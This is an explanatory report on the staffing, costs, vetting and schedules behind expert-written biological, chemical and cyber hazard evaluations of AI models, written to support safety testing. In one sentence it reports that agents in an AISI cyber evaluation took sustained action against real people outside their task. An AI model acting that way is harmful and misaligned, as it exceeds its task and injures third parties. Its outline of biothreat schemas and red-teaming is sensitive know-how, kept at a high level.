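# The labour, expertise and calendar time needed to build expert-written hazard evaluations of AI models

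## What a hazard evaluation consists of and how its labour is counted

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skill that could help someone cause biological, chemical or cyber harm. Most such tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A growing number concern agents, which are language models that can also run software, search the web and work through a long task with little human help. Virologists, chemists, molecular biologists and professional network security testers write many of the questions and tasks. An organisation that wants a new evaluation has to find these specialists, pay them and wait until they have time.

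### Why developers and governments commission them

A developer uses the results of a hazard evaluation to decide how much protection a model needs before release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter tier of safeguards because its tests no longer allowed it to rule out significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the practice of eight developers. They thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, although in their view existing tests gave no strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon. Some companies write particular tests into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, which ties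 a threshold to an internal set of biology and chemistry queries made with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

Governments run their own tests partly because developers have a motive to test or report too little, since doing so spares them extra safeguards. Ho and Berg suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust for this reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of this work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on their joint test of a Chinese model. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI often has only a short time to test a model before its release, so an evaluation that is still being built when that time begins comes too late for that model.

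### What the commissioner receives

A finished evaluation has four parts: the items (questions, prompts or tasks), the answers or scoring guides, a set of human scores for comparison, and rules on who may see what. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has all four. It consists of three computer-based biology tasks for agents, each with up to ten variants. A program scores each submission against fixed criteria. Biologists attempted the same tasks, and the published paper leaves out the prompt for the most sensitive one.

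A model's score is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own sub-fields. A model that scored 40% would therefore beat the experts' average, even though 40% would be a failing mark in most school exams.

Handling rules exist because of information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The rules also make results harder to check. In one of its trials, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the baseline score of 25%, which works out to 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether a score that high was possible, because Anthropic had published neither the scoring guide nor the range of the scale.

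One evaluation rarely covers a whole threat. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai writes that SecureBio measures one specific capability per evaluation and then assembles a suite for each route to harm. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a similar division by a developer, with tests of knowledge, tests of experimental design, and private evaluations of high-risk workflows. A labour estimate for one evaluation therefore usually covers only a fraction of the work needed to evaluate a threat.

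### Five forms, from the least labour to the most

**Multiple-choice questions** are marked by a computer that compares letters, so nearly all the human work lies in writing and checking them. A harmless invented example would ask which of four temperatures suits baker's yeast overnight. Question sets can be large. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. Sets also differ a good deal in what they require of an author. Ho and Berg compare many of that benchmark's items to quiz questions, and regard the Virology Capabilities Test as much more informative because its authors tried to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

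**Open-ended questions with rubrics.** An open-ended question can have many reasonable answers, so the specialist has to foresee them and write a rubric, a scoring guide for marking the answers. For example, if a question asks what to check first, and why, when a student's culture plates show no bacterial colonies after a night in the incubator, the rubric might give points for checking the temperature or proposing a control plate. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, used long biology questions with detailed rubrics, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and had a language model mark the answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more laborious method, in which experts weighed the importance of each indicator in the rubric and a specialist applied it to every participant's final plan. Marking by hand takes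 more specialist time whenever the test is repeated.

**Agent tasks** require the model to produce something that works. In one task from Liu and colleagues, an agent writes a script for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software checks whether the code runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are right. The team also ran model-written scripts on a real robot three times, and all three runs assembled the DNA correctly. In cyber security, the usual agent task is a "capture the flag" challenge, where the agent must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. Marking is easy because a program only has to compare two strings, but someone has to build the server.

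A **cyber range** is an isolated network of computers built for practising or testing attacks. For example, the agent might start on an ordinary employee's machine at a mock company and have to reach a database of invented customer records. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. A realistic range needs firewalls, several operating systems, working monitoring tools and a coherent trail of clues from one machine to the next. Ghanem suspects that few suitable ranges exist because the people able to build them are busy defending similar real networks.

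An uplift study compares how well people perform a harmful task, or a proxy for one, with and without an AI model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that included pipetting and keeping cells alive in culture. All of them had the internet, and half also had language models. Only nine people completed the core sequence of tasks, four of them with AI, so even a trial of this size gave little evidence about the difference between the groups.

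This order is rough, and an evaluation's size can change it. Participants in the human test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* had five hours to write a plan and did no laboratory work, so the test could not capture tacit knowledge or manual skill. A study of that kind may well take less labour than a good cyber range. The time test-takers need is another rough guide. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) allowed novices 1.5 hours per task on several question sets in multiple-choice or similar formats, five hours on the agent tasks of ABC-Bench and 13 hours on a long-form virology exercise.

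### Who does the work

The specialist author drafts items with their answers or rubrics. Another specialist, the validator, then decides whether to keep, repair or drop each item. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer legitimate ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. A coverage analysis also found gaps, which a second round of writing filled.

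A red-teamer plays an adversary to find out what harmful help a model gives, and produces transcripts and a written judgement. AISI's cyber team avoids the term because people use it for too many things. Ghanem uses "probing", which includes sitting down with a model and a hard task to see what it takes to get the task solved. A baseliner attempts the items so that model scores can be compared with human scores. Liu and colleagues required baseliners to have a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and two years of Python programming, which considerably reduces the number of eligible people.

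Engineers build the test environment and the marking software. Security reviewers decide whether a test is safe to run and who may see its contents, while legal reviewers settle confidentiality agreements and terms of publication. These reviewers may work few hours but can still halt the evaluation. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several teams tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), most evaluation activity could resume only around the start of October.

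One person can fill several of these roles. The exception is validation, since authors cannot usefully check their own items.

### Person-months and calendar time

A person-month is 160 hours of one person's work. Calendar time is the weeks or months between commissioning an evaluation and being able to use it. A full-time employee can complete a person-month of work in one month, but an academic who can spare five hours a week needs 32 weeks. A budget in person-months would list the same amount of labour for both.

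The gap matters because models keep improving while an evaluation is being built. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's model solved the range in all 12 runs. The institute's chief executive said he had expected it to last a lot longer. The range was then most of the way to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test can no longer distinguish between them or rule out risk.

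Extra people shorten calendar time only where they work on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose that, for a small question set, authors write for four weeks, validators check for three, and baseliners then sit the test over another three. Each group waits for the one before, so the project takes at least ten weeks. Meanwhile, an engineer spends six weeks on marking software that nobody needs until the baseliners start in week eight, so a second engineer would save no time. If the software took nine weeks, the baseliners would start two weeks late and delay the whole project by the same amount.

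The labour needed to produce a set of usable items depends on the survival rate, which is the share of drafted items that remain after checking and piloting. Suppose authors draft 200 items at four hours each and 120 survive. The survival rate is 60%, and the 800 hours of drafting (five person-months) come to 6.7 hours per usable item. At a survival rate of 30%, 120 usable items would take 400 drafts and ten person-months. An effort formula therefore has to start from the number of drafts, but published item counts usually include only the items that survived.

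### Piecing the record together

Few projects publish the hours worked, so anyone estimating the labour and calendar time behind an evaluation must rely on staffing counts, payments, item counts and the occasional date. They must also distinguish between the project's reported figures, calculations based on those figures, and assumptions.

| Evaluation | Reported | Derived | Labour outside the figure |
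|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench (Liu and colleagues) | 175 hours by baseliners; $200 per finished task | 1.1 person-months | Task design, software, laboratory runs |
| *BioTIER* | 15 authors, 542 prompts, three review rounds | About 36 prompts per author | Hours per prompt, rejected drafts |
| Zero Energy (Constantin) | Five months to design, build and secure | None without a team size | All person-hours |
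| Laboratory uplift trial (Hong and colleagues) | 39 four-hour sessions; 128 of 153 people attended at least 35 | At least 17,920 participant hours, or 112 person-months, if each session ran its full length | Staff, safety training, analysis |

The gaps are large enough to change an estimate severalfold. If each BioTIER prompt took one hour to draft, the 542 prompts represent 3.4 person-months of writing; at three hours each, they represent about ten. The labour behind Zero Energy cannot be estimated even this roughly. Over five months, two full-time builders would contribute ten person-months and ten builders would contribute fifty. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also mentions a contribution from the National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted on its harder ranges.

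Payments can give a rough estimate of the hours worked. A baseliner who used the full five hours on an ABC-Bench task earned $40 an hour. If a project disclosed only its $10,000 budget for specialists, that rate would imply 250 hours of work, but a rate of $80 an hour would imply 125.

Many published hour figures measure how long a test takes to solve rather than how long it took to build. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. That estimate covers one attacker working through the finished network and excludes the time engineers spent building it.

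## Specifying the threat and recruiting the specialists

Before anyone writes an item, the commissioner has to decide who the imagined attacker is, what harm they intend and which steps towards it to test. These decisions determine which specialists to recruit. A commissioner who hires a panel of biologists before choosing the threat may find that nobody on the panel has done the work the items describe.

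### Choosing the actor and the harm

A threat model is a short written account of who might cause harm, what skill and money they have, and what stands in their way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The group wants to synthesise an agent from the most strictly controlled tier of a US government list of pathogens and toxins. *STREAM* assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. A model that gave them doctoral-level advice on technique would therefore be worrying, so laboratory troubleshooting questions are a sensible test. The same questions would reveal little about the risk from a state weapons programme, whose staff already know the techniques. Many companies describe the threats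 that concern them most in their safety policies, and can save time by reusing those descriptions.

No budget covers every actor and every harm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to CAISI's predecessor about specialised biological models, recommends starting with capabilities that could enable a pandemic. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) put more weight on attackers with little skill, who they think are more likely to attempt an attack, gain more from a model's help and can still do substantial damage. The two priorities call for different specialists. The Johns Hopkins list leans towards viruses, so a commissioner who adopted it would recruit virologists, whereas Ackerman and colleagues began with bacteria.

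### From a threat to a list of questions

Ackerman and colleagues' framework has five levels, and the top two make up the Bacterial Biothreat Schema. Categories are the broad activities that make up a biological attack, such as production. Each category contains elements, such as the first small-scale culturing, and each element contains tasks, the specific things an attacker would have to do. The next level is queries, the questions an attacker might ask while doing those tasks. One published example is what to do with a culture plate after spreading bacteria on it, which microbiology students learn in their first year. The lowest level is the prompt, the exact wording a tester gives a model, and one query may need several prompts. An evaluator can trace any answer back to the part of the threat it concerns. If a new technology changes one task, the team can revise that branch and keep the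 rest.

The team drafted the upper levels from its earlier work and the literature. Ten biosecurity experts then criticised the draft, and the revised version had nine categories and 27 elements. The same experts listed the tasks, and 117 remained after the team merged duplicates. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both, and estimated how much a language model could help with it. The team asked for requirements that would hold for at least five years, so that the list would stay useful as products changed.

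Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries. The team included beginners because experts may not think of the questions a beginner would ask. Each task went to at least three writers, including at least one expert, and the tasks where AI seemed likely to help most went to five. The writers produced 2,991 queries. Reviewers removed those that were unintelligible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general and some that were already specific enough to serve as prompts. That left 1,361 queries, or 46%. Some of the rest may still be useful elsewhere.

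The paper doesn't report hours, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Fifteen writers produced about 200 queries each. At an assumed five minutes per query, the writing would have taken about 250 hours, or 1.6 person-months. At ten minutes, it would have taken about 500 hours, or 3.1 person-months. Neither estimate includes the ten experts' work on the schema and the tasks, or the reviewers' later work. The team also still had to write and test the prompts before it had any finished items.

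### Why the schema goes beyond biology

Queries about deciding on a biological weapon, selecting a target and avoiding detection make up 367 of the 1,361, or 27%. Ackerman and colleagues include these subjects because they interact with the biology. For example, the choice of agent can affect the choice of target, and different production methods require different precautions against discovery. In earlier experiments, which they cannot describe for confidentiality and security reasons, they saw models give large amounts of operational help. They also include the decision to attack because access to a model might make someone more confident of succeeding.

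A microbiologist could not write those parts alone. The experts' current or former employers included the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, the US National Intelligence Council and the University of Birmingham's Institute of Microbiology and Infection. The query writers included a professor of terrorism studies. As far as the team knew, nobody involved had planned a biological attack, so they all reasoned from past cases. A real attacker might think of something they did not, so the team recommends combining such question sets with red-teaming.

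### Deciding which steps to test

Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for agent evaluations in biosecurity and used them to design ABC-Bench. Four concern what to test:

- capabilities that could help someone cause significant biological harm, chosen in the light of past attempts and future technology, while keeping information hazards small;
- models working as agents, with the tools they would have in practice;
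- a diverse range of tasks across benchmarks;
- tasks that correspond to successive steps on one path to harm.

The other three concern measurement. Scoring should be objective and reproducible, the test should be quick to run on many models, and the human baselines should be precisely specified. Liu and colleagues prefer fully automatic scoring. Their second choice is scoring by a language model that someone has checked for reliability, and they would use human experts only where nothing else works.

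These principles can conflict. Software can easily check a DNA sequence or a robot script, but not a plan for avoiding suspicion. ABC-Bench gives as its most important limitation that an agent can do most of the work by writing code. A commissioner who insists on automatic marking will save specialist time whenever the test is repeated, but will probably lose much of what the terrorism and law-enforcement experts contributed to Ackerman's schema.

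It also helps to settle the task before recruiting people to attempt it. Liu's team kept improving its prompts after the baseliners had finished, and the models worked from later versions with fewer hints. The human and model scores therefore come from slightly different tests, which weakens the comparison that the seventh principle is meant to protect. Repeating the human part on the final version could have taken up to another 175 hours.

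### The cost of skipping the specification

Ackerman and colleagues describe how results can mislead if a team instead collects as many biology questions as possible and reports the total score. A model might fail 75% of the questions, but the 25% it answers correctly could add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task, which the low score would hide. In another of their examples, two models face 100 questions in ten groups of ten, each group measuring a different aspect of risk. One model answers four questions correctly in every group and scores 40, while the other answers everything correctly in five groups and nothing in the rest, and scores 50. The totals do not show which model is more dangerous, because that depends on what those five groups measure.

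Overlapping questions waste labour as well as distorting the score. If 20 questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that acquires it gains 20 marks at once, and the commissioner has paid specialists to write 20 questions when one would have been enough. Ignoring the type of attacker causes a different error. Ackerman and colleagues think that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark concentrates on sophisticated threats, so it may not measure much of the risk from a small cell asking basic questions.

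These examples are hypothetical. The paper does not show that an evaluation built on a schema predicts danger better than a large unstructured set of questions. The stronger reason to do this work first is to save labour, because a few weeks with a small panel can prevent a much larger group from writing items that nobody can interpret.

### Who may see what

The project should set its access rules before it invites outsiders, because the rules limit whom it can invite and what it can show them. Ackerman and colleagues published the names of their nine categories but withheld the details of the last four after an information hazard review. They will share the full schema on request with people with an established record in AI safety work. Only vetted users can see the ordered list of 117 tasks, because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

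A full list of tasks can be more dangerous than any of its parts, so it makes sense to give each writer only a portion. Ackerman's team assigned each expert a subset of the tasks according to expertise, and this arrangement can also limit how many people see the whole list. But writers who see only their own portion cannot spot gaps or duplicates elsewhere, so someone with full access has to look for them. Other checks, such as export-control review, have to wait until there are drafts.

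### Why one biology expert cannot replace another

Suppose an item describes cells that normally stick to the bottom of a dish but are floating the next morning, and asks for the most likely cause. A handbook might list old growth medium, the wrong coating on the dish, and too long in the enzyme that loosens cells for transfer. Someone who has grown that cell type every week for three years knows which cause is usually to blame and which detail in the description rules out the others. A bacteriologist with an equally good doctorate may find all three plausible and be unable to choose between them.

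A validator from the wrong specialism might therefore approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. Recruitment at the AI Security Institute reflects these divisions. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists virologists and bacteriologists separately among the team's members, alongside behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and software engineers.

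Experts need experience with the tools a task requires as much as with the organism. Liu and colleagues checked baseliners' CVs for two years of Python, yet several made coding errors. For two of the three tasks, a practising biologist would more naturally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand than write a script. The low human scores may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar tools rather than weak biology, so recruiters have to check CVs for recent practice with the method in the item, as well as for a degree. The team acknowledges that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and suggests testing other kinds of expert in future.

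Narrow requirements also increase the number of people a project must recruit. For example, an evaluation might cover eight specialised topics, each needing an author and a validator with the same practical experience. If nobody can cover two topics, the project has to recruit 16 people. At one eight-hour day each, they would contribute 128 hours, less than one person-month. Finding them, checking their CVs and arranging their contracts could easily take longer than their work on the items.

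### Contracts, conflicts of interest and hiring time

Freelance work requires the least commitment. Liu and colleagues had baseliners fill in an intake form, hired at least some of them through the freelance site Upwork, and paid them as they completed each task. This suits people who want to keep their main job, as many laboratory specialists will.

A government post requires much more. The AI Security Institute's advertisement lists six steps, with no timetable: an application, a screening interview, a take-home test, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. The successful candidate must live in the UK and work at least nine days a fortnight, which rules out most people who run a university laboratory. The institute's process for its *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* is shorter. Candidates submit a CV and then have one 45-minute conversation, but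 only UK nationals may apply.

AISI has also needed help with the ordinary rules of public hiring. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a process that the institute devised under the Commission's guidance to compete for scarce specialists. The Commission has since used the approach with other organisations. At CAISI, the chemistry and biology team works with outside experts from government, industry and other evaluators. According to NIST's hiring page, another CAISI team was not hiring directly but took part in a research fellowship with application rounds in February and August, so a candidate who missed one round would wait about six months for the next.

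The clearest published figure for hiring time comes from *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), which examined how quickly the US government could bring in AI security experts during a crisis. Even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. Each route also has a drawback. One is closed to employees of for-profit companies, and another bars appointees from work that regular agency staff already do. A third lets agencies use outsiders more freely but gives them no way to share the cost with the outsiders' employers.

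Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of available experts. Many AI experts hold shares or stock options in the companies whose models a government would test. Selling them for a short appointment is unattractive, and restrictions on later employment may last long after it ends. The institute was writing about emergencies, but its list of relevant skills includes model evaluation and red-teaming, so the same obstacles apply to a planned project. A planned project can start the paperwork early and use standing contracts that keep experts on retainer, although agencies need a long time to set up the most flexible kind.

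### Security clearance

Specialists need clearance when they use classified information or join a government team that requires it. Liu and colleagues give no indication that their freelancers needed clearance, but AISI's biological models post requires both Security Check clearance and the more intrusive Developed Vetting. Candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years for the first and about ten for the second.

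The latest US figures come from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projected that vetting in April to June 2026 would take 146 days for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearance, and 82 days for moderate-risk positions, including those that need Secret clearance. Both figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Defence contractors wait longer. In September 2026, the recruitment and news site ClearanceJobs reported official averages, covering every case, of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. For Top Secret, the background investigation took 97 days and the decision that followed took 126.

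| Group and basis | Higher level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| US government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, April–June 2026, projected (Performance Accountability Council) | 146 days; target 75 | 82 days; target 40 |
| US defence contractors, average of all cases, 2026 (ClearanceJobs) | 243 days | 197 days |
| UK, targets in 2022 rather than actual times (National Audit Office) | 95 days | 25 days |

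US clearance times have improved recently. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, but the council's figure for high-risk positions then fell from 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 148 in the first quarter of 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that the US government's civilian cyber defence agency still had a backlog. The agency may well want to hire some of the people a cyber evaluation would need.

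Britain publishes less about vetting times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the vetting service completed 7% of Developed Vetting cases within the target time in April 2022 and 54% by November. The responsible minister later told Parliament that the service was consistently meeting its targets (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). He repeated this in April 2026 but declined to release detailed performance data (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*). A British commissioner therefore has official assurance that vetting is on time, but no current average to use in a schedule.

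An expedited US appointment to a Top Secret post would take about eight to eleven months if clearance began only after hiring ended (three to six for hiring and nearly five for clearance). By comparison, AISI built its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in five months. But about 80% of workers undergoing vetting can start sooner, on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. For high-risk posts, that decision took 24 days in the latest quarter. A new specialist might draft items from public literature while waiting for full clearance, and see classified material only after it is granted.

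Recruiting someone who already holds a clearance is faster still. Within the US Department of War, accepting an existing clearance takes about two days. But few people may have both a clearance and recent practice with the method, and a commissioner in a hurry may be tempted to recruit someone who has the clearance without the practice.

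## Writing biology and chemistry questions

Specialists with recent laboratory practice can write about failures that were never published in a journal. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test came from niche practical problems that the contributing virologists had met in their own experiments. To turn such a problem into a question, the author has to choose a point that matters to the threat, make sure a web search won't reveal the answer, write the answer or rubric, and leave out anything an attacker could use. Authors go back and forth between these steps, as a harmless example with baker's yeast shows.

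### Choosing a point that matters

The question writer starts from the threat model and identifies which failure would stop the attacker at a given step. The sample threat model in *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats laboratory technique as a barrier for novices. Technique includes noticing that a measurement is wrong, which a question can test without mentioning a dangerous organism.

Contracted experts wrote 125 troubleshooting questions for *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks. For each question, they took a laboratory protocol and introduced one error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous bad result. They then described the result and asked what the error was.

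For the yeast item, the author starts with a teaching protocol in which a student grows yeast in sugar broth, removes a sample every hour, dilutes it tenfold and measures how much light it blocks, which indicates how many cells it contains. The author then deletes the dilution step. Without it, the instrument reads too low once the culture is thick, so the readings level off while the yeast is still multiplying.

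Ho and Berg criticised the predecessor of LABBench2 for using invented errors, which they doubted resembled real ones. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Laurent's team let experts submit their own protocols, some of them unpublished, which partly addresses the second objection. Question writers can address the first by using mistakes they have made themselves.

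Experts can also write questions from published papers. For *BABE* (2026), a biology benchmark, they wrote three items for each paper or book chapter they selected. This makes output easy to plan, since 100 sources yield 300 drafts. But a model with web access may find the source, and a published paper seldom describes the failures that preceded the successful experiment.

### Making a web search insufficient

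A first draft of a question about yeast might ask why light readings from a culture level off. Anyone could quickly search for and copy out the two common explanations, that the yeast has run out of food or that the sample is too thick for the instrument.

The second draft adds that cell counts under a microscope keep rising after the readings level off, and that the student shakes the flask before taking each sample. The question now asks for the most likely cause and one quick way to confirm it. The rising counts make starvation unlikely, and the shaking makes it unlikely that the cells have settled. A search still returns the general explanations, but the test-taker has to work out which one fits the evidence.

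Question writers can check for themselves whether an answer is easy to find online. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that its team often checked drafts against Google Scholar to make sure the exact statement needed for the answer was not trivial to find. An answer that is hard to find at first can become easy to find later. The team had put 147 questions on the code-sharing site GitHub, other websites copied some of them, and human test-takers could then find the answers through Google.

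*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a general academic benchmark of 2,500 questions, used a stricter filter, rejecting draft questions that leading models answered correctly. This suits a test meant to stay difficult, but in a hazard evaluation it could remove the questions on which models already give dangerous help.

Ackerman and colleagues compared models with ordinary search tools, which is a better comparison for measuring hazard. They wanted prompts whose answers would help an attacker more than those tools do, because a model that only repeats public information adds little. But they noted that a model does give real help if it finds and combines public information far faster than a person could. A question writer who rejects every draft whose answer can be found by searching may therefore miss cases where a model would save an attacker months of reading.

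### Writing the answer and the rubric

The yeast rubric might give two points for saying that the sample is too dense for the instrument, one for using the microscope counts to rule out starvation, and two for proposing to dilute the last sample tenfold, read it again and multiply by ten.

Writing a rubric often reveals a fault in the question. For example, a test-taker might blame a failing lamp in the instrument, and nothing in the second draft rules that out. The author could award points for this answer, or add to the question that a reference sample still gives the correct reading. Adding this detail keeps one best answer, but the author then has to check the revised question again.

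The question and rubric also have to match. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, one prompt given to human participants did not mention a required part of the answer that three of the ten scoring criteria depended on, so the researchers could score participants only on the other seven. A colleague who attempted the item using only the participants' instructions would probably have caught the omission.

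The answer format also affects the labour. According to Ho and Berg, the Virology Capabilities Test can use questions with one correct option, questions with several correct options, or open-ended questions with rubrics. SecureBio, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, recommends the version with several correct options, where the test-taker must select all the correct statements and no incorrect ones. This version was harder for models than the open-ended one.

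If a question has five statements, each true or false, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with four options and one correct answer. But the author has to write five statements that other specialists will all judge in the same way. Each extra statement gives them another chance to disagree, and Ho and Berg note that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus.

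### Keeping out usable detail

The yeast item needs no redaction. When the real problem involves a dangerous organism, the author can substitute a harmless relative, replace the name with a placeholder, or keep the real name and restrict who sees the item. *STREAM* includes sample wording for a virology benchmark that avoids pathogens previously used as weapons but that its developers still consider informative.

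Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argue that substitutes can mislead because a model may be better or worse with the real pathogen. The public information on which models are trained generally includes less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but much more about the pathogen's history as a weapon. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which grew out of the bacterial schema, has one version with named bacteria and another with placeholders.

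The set's questions are open-ended and have no reference answers. This lowers the information hazard, because anyone who obtained the set would have the questions but no instructions. The authors also don't have to write answers, but specialists have to grade the model's responses, as 15 experts did in the pilot.

### What three projects produced

The table compares three biology evaluations that report how many specialists contributed.

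| Evaluation | Finished items (reported) | Specialists (reported) | Items per specialist (derived) | What an author has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 542 | 15 | 36.1 | A prompt, from one sentence to several paragraphs; no answer |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 107 | 14 | 7.6 | A task, usually with data files, and labels for the kind of risk |
| Virology Capabilities Test (AI Frontiers) | 322 | 57 | 5.6 | A practical question, often with an image, and its answer |

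*BioTIER* records only whether a model answers or refuses, so the team did not need to write reference answers. They wrote 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, 149 on research with both good and harmful uses, and 144 that a model should answer, many of them deliberately close to the boundary. They had first divided each group into themes to see which subjects still lacked prompts.

For the coverage analysis that led to the second round of writing, the team also had two of Google's Gemini models rate every approved prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. Many models would have appeared safer if the team had overlooked one high-risk theme, which the paper does not name, because most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in it.

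Items in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) usually contain more material. Most include a sequence, a protein structure, a protocol or a dataset, which the question writer has to find or prepare. The benchmark has 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research, each with a reference to a relevant paper, and 46 fictional requests whose danger becomes clear only when an agent analyses the attached data. The team published two examples and restricted access to the full set.

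### Why items per specialist is not a rate of work

Head counts do not show how long anyone worked, so the figures in the table cannot establish which group worked faster. BioTIER has more than six times as many prompts per specialist as the Virology Capabilities Test has finished questions per virologist, but the virologists could still have been faster. Suppose each of the 57 virologists worked one eight-hour day and each of the 15 BioTIER specialists worked ten. The virologists would then have spent 1.4 hours per finished question, and the BioTIER specialists 2.2 hours per prompt. These working times are invented, but they are consistent with the published counts.

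Contributions within a project can also be very uneven. *Soohak* (2026), a set of mathematics problems, received submissions from 101 mathematicians and students through its main system. Five students submitted 434 questions, or about 87 each, most of which went into an easier part of the collection. An average across all contributors would be a poor guide to the output of those five students or of a professor who submitted a single hard problem.

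It can be unclear who the head count includes. Seven of BioTIER's nine authors wrote, reviewed, edited or approved prompts, and the paper also thanks an anonymous group of experts for writing prompts. The count of 15 doesn't show how much of the writing staff did, or how many hours people spent reviewing colleagues' work. A commissioner who budgeted only for outside writers might therefore leave out much of the labour.

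Finally, the table leaves out rejected drafts, which also took time to write.

### From more than 7,000 candidates to 1,010

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark is unusual in reporting how many candidate prompts it started with. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 through web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and searches of existing question sets, and linked them to the tasks and queries in their schema.

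The team then removed duplicates, assessed whether each remaining prompt could reveal help from a model beyond what ordinary information sources offer, and applied general quality checks. This left 1,010 prompts, about 14% of the original set. The schema had 1,361 queries, so if each final prompt belongs to one query, at least 351 queries, about a quarter, ended up with no prompt.

A rejected candidate may have been well written. Three methods covering the same tasks will produce many similar questions, and a clear, accurate question may fail because a search engine answers it just as well. Questions from existing sets are easy to collect, so it can make sense to gather many and reject most of them.

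For this reason, the one-in-seven rate is a poor guide to projects with more laborious items. Suppose a team wants 322 finished questions, the number in the Virology Capabilities Test, and each draft takes three hours. At a survival rate of 60%, the team needs about 537 drafts and ten person-months of writing. At one in seven, it needs 2,254 drafts and 42 person-months. A sensible team would avoid writing so many careful drafts by first asking authors for a two-sentence outline of each item, and discarding duplicates and searchable questions before anyone wrote a rubric.

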